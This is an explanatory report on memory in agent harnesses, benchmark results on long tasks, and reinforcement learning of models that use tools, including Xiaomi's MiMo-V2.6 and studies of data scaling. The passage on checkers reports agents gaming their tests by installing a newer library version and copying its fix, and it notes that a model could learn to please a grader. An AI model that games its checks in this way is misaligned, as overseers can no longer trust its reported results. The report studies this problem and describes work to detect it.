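GPT-5.5 often mistook the games for familiar ones, such as *Breakout*, and kept switching between guesses about which one it was playing. ARC Prize studied the model's reasoning in a separate run that prompted it to explain itself, because the standard harness did not return that reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on the benchmark. The Duke experiment suggests that perception is not the only obstacle, because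 Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game through the same text interface.

The same early models did far better with more support. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% as a coding agent without the log, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with it. These scores are from public games, so they aren't exactly comparable with the official ones, but they suggest that GPT-5.5 gained at least as much from moving from the bare harness to a coding agent with tools as it did from then adding a complete log.

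A small model without elaborate memory won the first round of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. The winning entry used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote Python to play the games, and its harness dropped the oldest messages, as the official one did. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the team credited its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-made tools made the model worse. The second-placed entry kept a running memory of its reflections, but the two entries differed in too many ways for their ranking to show much about the effect of memory.

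## Memory experiments on long tasks and repeated tasks

In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, memory helped a model keep track of a single game. An agent can also use memory to carry lessons from finished tasks to new ones. The two uses need separate tests because a lesson from an earlier task, unlike a record of the current task, is relevant only if the new task resembles the earlier one.

### Writing, selecting, retrieving and updating

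*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that should have transferred a customer to a human. The agent recognised this and reminded itself on each retry, but never made the tool call that carries out the transfer. The paper's harness, Living-Harness, turned the failure into a lasting memory.

It did so by writing an entry after the task. A language model reads the transcript and an evaluator's verdict, then records the situation, the mistake and the action that would have fixed it. An entry is no use if it is too vague to act on. In this case, the agent already knew that it should transfer the customer, so the entry had to name the missing tool call. An agent that judges its own work without an outside verdict may also record a false lesson.

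The harness then selects which entries to keep. Living-Harness discards any that the evidence doesn't support or that conflict with its fixed rules. Recuris, the system in Yu, Wu and colleagues' *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), accepts a change only if it repairs the failed task without breaking tasks the agent could already do. Filtering helps prevent bad advice from piling up, but a strict filter may reject everything. Thirteen runs of Recuris's procedure accepted no changes on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose command-line tasks have little in common.

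During a new task, the harness retrieves the entries that seem relevant. Living-Harness, for example, retrieves the three best matches. But a search can pick the wrong entries or supply the right one long before the agent needs it. For customer-service tasks, Recuris therefore waits until the model drafts a tool call that would change something, then holds the call back and shows the model the matching entry.

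Finally, entries need updating, because facts change. Jarmak cites an experiment in which two models wrote code using retrieved snippets, some of which described functions that had since changed. Given only outdated snippets, one model wrote incompatible calls in 15 of 17 cases and the other in 13. Given only current snippets, neither wrote any. Without snippets, the models also tended to fail, but not by calling the outdated functions. Adding current snippets to the outdated ones cut incompatible calls by 47 to 65 percentage points, so stale notes do less harm when the agent can also see the current code.

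### One long task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific analysis, formal proofs and games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. During a run, the agent could submit its work to a separate program, which graded it against hidden criteria and returned feedback. The table shows the average of the best scores so far, out of 100.

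| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

The gains slow over time. Every model reached at least 69% of its final score within two hours, and Opus 4.8 gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours. A log-sigmoid function of elapsed time fits the averages closely, but three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well.

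A best-so-far score can rise through luck alone, because each attempt is another chance to find a good solution. ByteDance therefore compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, feedback and history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, and received the best of the six scores. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts averaged 36.1.

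The 6.9-point gap is good evidence that the agent gained from more than repeated attempts. But the gap reflects the benefit of everything the agent kept, including half-finished work. A restarted agent can't complete anything that takes longer than two hours, whatever it has learned. Testing a third version that inherited the best files but none of the history would have separated the effect of unfinished work from the effect of lessons.

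In one run in the same study, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave analysis from detector data. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. The largest jump came after feedback showed that its estimate of how the source moved was the weakest part of the answer. GPT-5.5 then worked only on that part and raised the part's score from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour. An agent that restarted would have had to find the weakness again.

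External memory did not fully replace working context in these runs. With the same workspace and harness, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher on 42 tasks after two hours with a context window of 1 million tokens than with 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. On ARC-AGI-3, the window size hardly mattered once the harness kept a complete log, whereas the agents in *EdgeBench* had to rely on their files and on compaction.

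Newer models also seem to learn faster within a run. On 18 tasks where first attempts scored about the same across models, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much over the next two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A larger share of the later models' submissions were improvements. This fits the idea that better models get more out of accumulated experience, but ByteDance ran the restart comparison only on Opus 4.8, so that comparison can't confirm the idea.

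Anthropic tested its memory tool on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. Context editing, which clears old material from the prompt, improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and context editing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. If these are relative gains, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39/1.29). Anthropic doesn't report the baseline score or the number of tasks. It also gives no result for the memory tool alone, so the test can't show whether the two gains compound.

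Context editing may have produced most of the gain because it prevented outright failures. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, it cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the context window. Anthropic advises developers to clear bulky documents from the context, compact long conversations, and use the memory tool for knowledge that must survive between sessions, so a search that fits in one session is a poor test of the memory tool.

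The largest effect in this group comes from *Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026). The agent adjusts the hidden parameters of a simulated battery until its output matches measured data, and a memory records what the agent tried in each round and what happened. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight cases, the average error was 3.33% with this memory and 32.94% without it.

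An agent that can't see its earlier guesses can barely search, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable. The size of the loss is uncertain, because one case whose error grew by 237 points would account for the whole difference between the averages. Errors that large are plausible, since the unadjusted parameters gave average errors above 100% on the full set of cases for this type of battery. The experiment shows that an agent needs its history while it works on a problem, but it doesn't test whether lessons carry over to the next battery.

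The same memory did little for a weaker model. With the full harness, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen still had an error of 30.08%, close to that of the 32-billion version without memory. The 14-billion version with the full harness had an error of 4.02%. To do well on this task, an agent needed both a capable model and a record of its attempts.

### Lessons from earlier tasks

Du and colleagues tested Living-Harness with GPT-5.2 on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The harness keeps memory entries and a graph of which action should follow which situation. The last row of the table shows Reflexion, an older method in which the agent reflects and retries.

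| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full Living-Harness | 83.09% |
| Without the graph | 79.50% |
| Without memory entries | 77.34% |
| With a generic procedure for writing entries | 73.38% |
| Reflexion | 73.02% |

Memory entries account for 5.75 points, or 16 of the 278 tasks. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the result is suggestive but not firm. The score fell by more when the harness kept both kinds of memory but wrote them with a generic procedure. That version solved only one more task than Reflexion, so poorly written memory helped very little.

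The test probably overstates how well the lessons would work on new tasks. Living-Harness's score on the shop tasks rose from 57.0% to 86.0% over three rounds. Every round's score corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 114 shop tasks, which suggests that the agent repeated the tasks it had learned from. An entry could then contain the fix for the same task the agent was attempting again. The headline average also uses the airline score from the second round, which was one task better than the third.

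Yu and colleagues kept their test tasks out of the learning process. Recuris has two kinds of memory, a set of skills stored from earlier tasks and a working state that lists the current task's goals. The harness marks a goal as done only when a tool's output confirms it. The main experiment used a ByteDance model and 114 shop tasks, with four attempts at each.

| | No stored skills | Stored skills |
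|---|---|---|
| No working state | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| Working state | 82.0% | 83.6% |

The stored skills added 2.0 points on their own, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to 7.9, and 1.5 points on top of the working state. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The working state alone added 23.9 points. The two did not compound, because their combined score is close to what adding the separate gains predicts, which is 84.0% in points and 83.2% in log-odds.

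The working state helped because the agent usually knew what to do but often didn't do it. In conversations that required a change to the shop's records, the agent made no change 42% of the time without Recuris and 16% of the time with it. But the harness also reviews some actions before they run and controls when a conversation may end, so the 23.9 points reflect these controls as well as memory.

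Learning from earlier tasks still contributed something. On four other models, Yu and colleagues found that the harness had no measurable effect before it had learned anything. Its learning procedure can revise the rules for tracking and checking goals as well as the skills. The experiment without stored skills kept those revised rules, so the useful lessons on the shop tasks were probably in the rules. The timing of the skills also mattered. When the model saw all its stored skills on every turn and decided for itself when to use them, it solved 65.6% of the tasks, 18 points lower than when the harness chose the timing.

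Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* that lessons work better when they change the software around the model, called the harness. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, the builder, write harnesses for weaker models. The builder learned general lessons from about 10% of the tasks in two benchmarks, and the team tested the result on the rest. The scores are averages over three weaker models and both benchmarks.

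| | No lessons | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, lessons given to the weaker model as text | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| Custom harness, lessons given to the builder | 56.4% | 65.3% |

If the separate gains simply added together, in either points or log-odds, the score would be about 58%. The actual score is 7 points higher. This is one of the clearer cases of compounding, but it isn't a perfect two-by-two test because the lessons went to a different model in each row. A builder with the lessons could turn them into validation tools, stored records and checks before submission, while the weaker model had to remember to apply them. Other kinds of written advice, drawn from the weaker models' own attempts, also left the average between 51.2% and 54.4%. The team limited only the weaker model's computation, so the comparison leaves out the computation GPT-5.6 Sol used to write a harness for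 every task.

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested stored strategy guides on the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, where a game takes hundreds of decisions. Their harness builds a new prompt for each decision instead of accumulating a transcript, so the team can switch each kind of memory on or off. Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games with each version of the harness.

| Version | Games won |
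|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no stored memory | 3 of 10 |
| Full prompt, no stored memory | 4 of 10 |
| Full prompt and guides by human authors | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt and guides from templates | 6 of 10 |
| Human-written guides and summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 |

Even if the guides did nothing, a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 6 wins would appear by chance more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Detecting a real improvement in win rate from 30% to 60% four times out of five would have taken about 42 games per version. The fairer comparison is between 4 and 6 wins, because the basic version also had a different prompt. Detecting a real difference of that size would take nearly 100 games per version. Because people wrote or designed the guides, the wins are also weak evidence about whether an agent can learn from its own experience. The summaries of earlier games, which came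 closest to a memory of experience, added no wins.

### The three-arm test

When an agent does better with a distilled lesson, the cause may be the distillation or simply the information from earlier attempts. To tell them apart, a researcher needs three versions of the agent: one with no memory, one with a raw copy of the earlier attempts, and one with a short lesson drawn from them. These invented scores show two possible outcomes:

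| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 50% |
| Raw copy of earlier attempts | 62% | 44% |
| Distilled lesson | 60% | 60% |

Comparing only the first and last rows gives the same 10-point gain in both outcomes. In outcome A, the agent does just as well with the raw copy, so distilling it saves tokens but adds no accuracy. In outcome B, the long transcripts distract the model, and distillation turns a loss into a gain. A researcher who instead omits the version with no memory may see the distilled lesson beat the raw copy and not notice that both make the agent worse.

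All three versions also need the same number of attempts, since a second try can succeed without any lesson from the first. For Terminal-Bench, Yu and colleagues compare an agent that updates its memory after each failure with one that retries with its memory frozen, and both share the same first attempt. The test tasks should also differ from the earlier ones, because a raw copy of a successful attempt contains the answer to that task.

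None of the ablations of Living-Harness, Recuris and *AgenticSTS* includes a version with a raw copy. The ARC-AGI-3 experiment with a complete game log comes closest to the full design, though only within a single game, and there the log worked better than the agent's own notes. That result favours keeping the original record alongside any summary. Jarmak describes such a design, in which the system stores the summary separately and can rebuild it, because details missing from a summary are lost if it overwrites the record.

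### Which tasks and models benefit

Lessons seem to help most when tasks share structure. Recuris improved scores most on the shop tasks, which share tools and rules, and on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families, where tasks in the same family follow the same steps. On Terminal-Bench, where Recuris's procedure found no lesson worth keeping across tasks, agents that could adapt within a task gained only 2.5 to 3.8 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant.

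On SkillFlow, larger models gained more from the same memory. Four models with 3 to 20 billion parameters gained at most 3.4 points, while Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion gained 16.6 and 13.5. The pattern also holds for the odds of success, which rose by a factor of 1.9 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 1.3 for the 9-billion one. It did not hold on the shop tasks, where the smallest model gained 13.4 points and the 35-billion-parameter model only 0.3. Strong models can still benefit on those tasks, since Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9%.

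A memory that helps one model may hurt another. When Cheng, Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen and DeepSeek the memory built for Gemini, Qwen's average game score rose from 14.6 to 26.9 and DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five games with or without the memory, and five games are too few to tell whether DeepSeek's fall was more than chance.

More attempts at the same tasks only partly solve the problem of small samples. Yu and colleagues ran 200 attempts per version on τ²-Bench's airline tasks, but across only 50 tasks. The full system scored 8.5 points higher than the plain agent, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 18.5. More attempts would measure the effect on those 50 tasks more precisely, but the result could still differ on another set.

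## Training runs in which the model acts with tools

Most of the comparisons so far added tools or memory to a model that had already been trained. Developers also run reinforcement learning while the model uses tools, which affects when it searches, which commands it runs and how it reacts to errors. The gain from giving a finished model tools may therefore include the benefit of practice with them during training.

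### Attempts made of many turns

When a model trains on mathematics alone, it writes every token of an attempt. In training with tools, an attempt is a complete run of the agent loop, so the model's writing alternates with the output of other programs. A program then checks the result.

The update adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens that the model wrote. Suppose an agent opens a 3,000-token file and then writes a 200-token correction. The file stays in the context and influences the correction, but the update makes only the correction's tokens more or less probable. The model did not choose the file's contents, and training it to predict them would encourage it to make up tool results.

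The model usually receives a reward only once, at the end of an attempt. Attempts in Xiaomi's training run averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. As in mathematics, GRPO also reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt, which here may include forty pointless searches. Xiaomi corrects this where a simple rule can detect the mistake, such as a malformed tool call. The tokens in that mistake get no credit if the attempt succeeds and a larger penalty than the other tokens if it fails. Xiaomi also uses rules to detect failures that weren't the model's fault and excludes them from the update.

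Attempts also take very different amounts of time. Xiaomi drew its tasks from 25 sources, and the average attempt took 66 times as long for the slowest source as for the fastest. If each update used the attempts that finished first, it would consist mostly of short tasks, so Xiaomi's software starts extra attempts at the slow ones. Once it has enough finished attempts for an update, it pauses the others and resumes them with the new weights, so a single attempt may contain output from more than one version of the model.

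Agents that operate a computer through its screen pose a further problem because every turn adds a screenshot. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training on such attempts. One turns every step into a separate training example with a single screenshot, so a 40-step attempt becomes 40 examples. The paper's own method lets screenshots accumulate to a limit, saves that stretch as one example, drops the five oldest images but keeps the text, then continues. This turned the same attempt into about eight examples and cut the time for a training step from 750 seconds to 265. Models also did best when they could see a moderate number of recent screenshots, solving 58.9% of test tasks with a setting of five, compared with 56.4% with one and 56.8% with fifteen.

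### What an environment needs

GRPO compares many attempts at the same task, so a training environment needs a starting state that software can restore exactly, a checker, and a way to run many copies at once. A code repository meets these conditions easily. The starting state is the code before a repair, and the checker is a set of tests. When a reference repair exists, Xiaomi requires the relevant tests to fail without it and pass with it, and repeats this check eight times to exclude tests with inconsistent results.

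Training on office work takes more preparation. Xiaomi builds local imitations of business software, with consistent files and databases, and gives each attempt its own copy, so an agent's mistakes affect only that copy and the next attempt starts from the same state.

Checkers for desktop tasks are harder to write, because a desktop has no built-in tests. Lv and colleagues used AI agents to write them. One agent proposed a task and wrote a program to check the result, another reviewed both for errors, and a third tried the task on a live desktop. The agents produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed all the filters. In a sample of attempts, human experts agreed with the checkers 82.5% of the time. Wrong verdicts weaken the training signal, but they reverse it only if the checker is more likely to pass a bad attempt than a good one.

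Models also learn to exploit their checkers. In Xiaomi's early experiments, agents that were supposed to repair a library sometimes installed a newer version of it and copied the fix. The company had a separate agent search every environment for such shortcuts, and kept removing them until that agent found no more. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though this figure excludes any cheating the auditors missed.

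### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi trained two models this way. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about a trillion parameters, with 42 billion active per token, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. Before reinforcement learning, both went through pretraining, further training on records of agents at work, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

Each update then used about 25,000 attempts (16 at each of 1,568 tasks), compared with 512 attempts for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, design 13% and general tool use 12%, and the rest were cybersecurity and long-context tasks. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. The cost for Pro was about 13 times DeepSeek's estimate for R1-Zero, although the two companies may price their GPUs differently. For Pro, generating the attempts and updating the weights each accounted for about 44%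 of the cost, and grading for about 13%.

Xiaomi spent that much on grading because passing a test is a crude measure of quality. For most coding tasks, an AI grader compares the attempts in a group and ranks the ones that pass. Xiaomi's version of GRPO subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so if 4 of 16 attempts pass, each of the four starts with an advantage of 0.75. If the grader gives the worse two half weight, the method scales all four advantages up to restore their original total, so the better two get 1.0 each and the worse two get 0.5 each. For some tasks that the model usually solves, Xiaomi instead multiplies the test result by two quality scores. The model can then learn even from a group in which every attempt passes, which it can't do under plain GRPO.

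In a controlled test on Flash, coding attempts grew rapidly longer without the ranking, more of them hit the length limit, and the model struggled to keep improving. The model trained with the ranking was still improving at step 52. More compute of the same kind would probably not have fixed the run without the ranking, because its plateau came from the reward.

The main measure of progress was DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. During reinforcement learning, Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7, roughly doubling the odds of success for both. The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0, so Pro was already 39 points ahead before this stage. Reinforcement learning added about a quarter of Pro's total gain over that model. As in DeepSeek's pipeline, some of the 39 points may also come from reinforcement learning, if models already trained that way wrote some of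 the agent records used earlier.

The models also used more tokens as their scores rose, so the gains in Xiaomi's curves, like those in R1-Zero's, reflect both better work and longer work. The published final scores, 71.9 for Pro and 67.9 for Flash, are a poor measure of what the main run added because they include the effect of a later stage in which the models learned from several specialised teachers.

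In a separate experiment, Xiaomi tested whether what a model learns in some harnesses carries over to others. It trained a model on four simple harnesses and measured its DeepSWE scores in three that it had not trained with, including Codex. The average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to use its training harnesses, at least within programming.

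Xiaomi also released a smaller experiment that separates two stages more cleanly. The company first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on data that MiMo generated, then ran GRPO separately for each subject.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning on MiMo's data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
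| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench (office work) | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| Small version of MiMo Visual Coding (websites) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on all 11 tests that Xiaomi reports, but fine-tuning had raised it more on eight of them. The model gained most from reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, where its odds of success nearly doubled.

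### Work that is harder to check

Xiaomi claims that reinforcement learning also helps with work that is harder to check, citing web development as an example. Pro and Flash both improved on MiMo Visual Coding during the run, and the small model gained 8.4 points on a shorter version. However, Xiaomi wrote the benchmark itself, and the shorter version has the same distribution of tasks as the training set.

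The training tasks also included design. Because a website has no single correct appearance, a grader first applied fixed criteria, such as whether the page runs and follows the request, and then compared the pages in a group. The gains therefore show that a model can learn from a grader's judgement, but not that practice on tasks with exact checks improves its taste in design. A model could also learn to make pages that the grader scores highly but people don't like.

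Xiaomi did not use reinforcement learning for some work, such as long game-development projects and scientific research, because reliable rewards were too hard to design. It taught those skills in the later stage, using specialised teacher models, some of which had been trained on written demonstrations.

### Checkable tasks that are expensive to repeat

In June 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that a training task must be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. He used this to explain slow progress in computer use, where a model works through a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. For example, it is easy to check whether a model has booked a flight on a live website, but each attempt takes minutes, the site may block automated visitors, and a successful booking costs money. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average for each success it can learn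 from. By contrast, a code repository can be copied a thousand times at little cost.

Lv and colleagues addressed this obstacle by running more than 100 desktops at once in containers, which are isolated copies of a computer system that software can reset. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on which people score 72.4%. The model's score rose from 43.9% to 68.7%, a 2.8-fold increase in its odds of success.

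| Version | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 68.7% |
| Without tasks built from the model's earlier attempts | 64.6% |
| Without frontier sampling | 63.7% |
| Without the sliding window of screenshots | 62.2% |
| Without any generated tasks | 43.9% |

The last row is the model's score before training, so the 24.8-point difference measures the effect of the entire reinforcement learning stage. The other rows measure the effects of parts of the method. The system builds tasks from earlier attempts by splitting failed tasks into easier ones and chaining solved tasks into harder ones.

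Frontier sampling chooses tasks that the model solves about half the time. It keeps a running estimate *p* of the success rate on each task and draws the task with a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\times 0.25^2}\right)$$

A task with a 50% success rate has a weight of 1 and one with a 10% or 90% rate has a weight of 0.28, so the 50% task is sampled about 3.6 times as often. The method picks a fifth of each batch at random from the remaining tasks. With this sampling, GRPO wastes less compute on groups of attempts that all get the same result. Frontier sampling and the sliding window mainly make training more efficient, so a longer run without them might recover some of the lost points.

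Lv and colleagues applied the same method to two other models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the three finished at 66.5%, 67.7% and 68.7%. One of the three models had started at 33.9%, according to its developer's report. The similar final scores suggest a shared limit, perhaps from the training tasks, the size of the models or the hardest tasks in the benchmark.

The generated tasks covered the same applications as the test, so the scores measure success on new tasks in familiar applications. Scores varied widely by task type, with Qwen3.5-9B solving 89.5% of the tasks in professional software but only 48.1% of those that involve several applications. Each attempt had a limit of 50 steps, which rules out very long tasks.

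Larger models have since done better on a revised version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. *MiMo-V2.6* reports scores of 82.0 for Pro, 83.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.0 for Claude Fable 5. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, but these models clearly complete most of the benchmark's short desktop tasks, so progress on that kind of work can no longer be described as slow.

These results still fit Patel's underlying point, because progress came where researchers had made desktops easy to copy and reset. Tasks that depend on other people, real payments or weeks of waiting remain hard to repeat, and it is unclear how far skill on easily repeated imitations carries over to them. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Claude Opus 5 both scored 31.6. Those tasks may just be harder, so the low score alone doesn't prove that training transfers poorly.

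### More environments, more tasks or more attempts

If environments are expensive, a developer needs to know how much a new one helps compared with more practice in the old ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts separately. It defines an environment as a distinct set of tools and rules for how those tools respond, so a Python tool that keeps variables between calls and one that doesn't are two environments. A new mathematics problem is a new task, and trying the same problem again in the same environment is another attempt.

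Their main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with Python, software repair, websites and other applications. They didn't fit a law to the success rate *p* itself. They converted it to an error measure, *L* = −ln *p*, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, *K* is a constant and *L*∞ is a floor that more data of that kind can't remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the part of *L* above the floor shrinks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts per pairing of task and environment. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that they tested.

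If a model succeeds 30% of the time, *L* is 1.20. He and colleagues put the floor at about 0.10, so more data could remove up to 1.10. Doubling the number of environments multiplies this 1.10 by 2 to the power −0.41, or 0.75. *L* then falls to 0.93, which corresponds to a success rate of 39%. The table gives the same calculation for the other two quantities, next to scores from the preliminary experiment that the team used to choose its settings.

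| Quantity doubled | Removable error eliminated | 30% would become | Scores in the preliminary experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments, 128 to 256 | 25% | 39.4% | 30.4% → 31.2% |
| Tasks, 5,120 to 10,240 | 16% | 36.0% | 29.8% → 30.9% |
| Attempts, 4 to 8 | 7% | 32.5% | 28.6% → 30.6% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the law because the actual gains are much smaller than predicted and their order is reversed. The experiment used the same model and subject, and the model was well below its ceiling, since a floor of 0.10 corresponds to a success rate of about 90%. The exponents are therefore a poor guide to how many points a developer would gain. He and colleagues claim only that the order holds, which this table doesn't support.

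A simpler comparison gives better evidence that variety matters, because it doesn't rely on a fitted curve and tests the model on repositories and applications outside its training set. He and colleagues trained on 64 software-repair environments with the same compute each time, but changed how many code repositories those environments came from. The model solved 18.0% of test tasks after training on 64 variations on one repository, and 26.1% after training on eight variations on each of eight repositories. The same change across applications raised the score from 28.1% to 36.5%.

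Adding environments helped more than adding tasks mainly when the environments had new content. When the team estimated the effects separately, new repositories, applications or websites had an exponent of 0.44, while new variations on an existing one had 0.28, about the same as new tasks. Changing only the random seed in an existing environment gave 0.07. The team also found that extra tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments, so environments and tasks make each other more useful.

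The best purchase also depends on price. He and his colleagues estimate that software can generate an environment for about $4.10, a task for about $0.18 and an attempt for about $0.02. At those prices, new tasks are a better buy than new variations on an existing repository. A new repository or application is the best buy if it costs less than about $40, but they think one with working tests plausibly costs more.

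Generated data also has limits. Mixtures of generated and real environments stayed within 5% of the results of real data alone up to a ratio of about nine to one. The limit was about three to one for tasks and about 1.4 to one for attempts. Running an environment's programs constantly checks its realism, whereas generated attempts mostly repeat what the model already does.

The team also tested an allocation based on its laws on a 14-billion-parameter model. That run scored 51.3%, against 42.9% for a run that used almost all of the same budget on repeated attempts. This supports using less of the budget on repetition, but it is one comparison on mathematics with models far smaller than MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

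### The missing control run

The experiments by Xiaomi and by Lv and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools it already has. Neither shows that tools and reinforcement learning compound, because every version of their models had tools, and the two-by-two test also needs scores without them.

Desktop tasks can't provide those scores, because a model that can't click or type would score zero on OSWorld both before and after training. The whole 24.8-point gain would then count as compounding under the test, even though the result would show only that the tasks require tools. Tasks that involve repairing a code repository have the same problem.

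A useful experiment would use problems that a model can attempt with or without tools, such as competition mathematics with an optional Python tool. Researchers would train two copies of the same starting model, one with the tool and one without it, on the same problems and with the same RL compute. They would then test the starting model and both trained copies with and without the tool, under the same limit on answer length.

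Text-only training adds some amount to the model's score without Python, and giving the starting model Python adds another. If the copy trained with Python gained more than the sum of the two, the effects of tools and reinforcement learning would compound when measured in percentage points. Repeating the comparison in log-odds would show whether that result depends on the unit. If the text-only copy, when given Python, scored as well as the copy that had practised with it, better general reasoning would be enough to explain the gain, and training with tool calls would have added nothing of its own.

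The gains from reinforcement learning and tool use seem likely to compound, since practice with a tool should make each call more useful. But Cheng and colleagues got mixed results on tool calls when they trained on mathematics alone, so developers can't assume that reasoning and tool use improve together.

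## Estimates drawn from published benchmark scores

Developers could measure what reinforcement learning adds by training a control model, but they seldom publish such runs. Outside researchers have therefore tried to estimate it from the scores and charts that companies release, mainly for reasoning models. A reasoning model may beat its predecessor because reinforcement learning taught it to reason better, or because it uses many more tokens on each question. The difference affects cost because a developer pays for training once but for extra tokens on every query.

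### Reading a split off a chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, plots accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises smoothly along both compute axes, which are logarithmic. OpenAI also reports that, with the same weights, o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems with one answer each, 83% with the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

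To split a gain between training and longer answers, a researcher needs the score and answer length of the model before reasoning training, and the scores of the trained model at several lengths. Suppose the older model scores 20% with answers of 1,000 tokens, and the trained one scores 25% at 1,000 tokens, 55% at 10,000 and 69% at 30,000. Training added 5 points at equal length, and making answers 30 times as long added the other 44.

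The calculation attributes those 44 points to length, but the older model might gain nothing from 30,000 tokens. If it still scored 20% at that length, the 44 points would require both training and length, and they would count as compounding in the two-by-two test. If it scored 64%, the two effects would add, and the split would be right. The best-known published splits don't include the older model's score at the longer length.

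### Ho and Berg's even split

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (August 2025), expresses the gain from reasoning models as the increase in pretraining compute that would raise scores by the same amount. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. On the science test GPQA Diamond, o1's training was equivalent to a ninefold increase in GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Their central estimate across models and tests was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

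One estimate separates the effect of reasoning training from that of extra thinking tokens by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with extended thinking on or off. It assumes that this model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off then measures the effect of the training, and the further improvement with thinking on measures the effect of the extra tokens. The two contributions were roughly equal. Since they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each.

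Ho and Berg point out a weakness in this split. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the half they credit to training came from longer answers. Turning thinking on increased the output another 10 to 20 times. They also caution that they had little data, that other improvements may have affected the comparison, and that their assumption about the base model is a guess.

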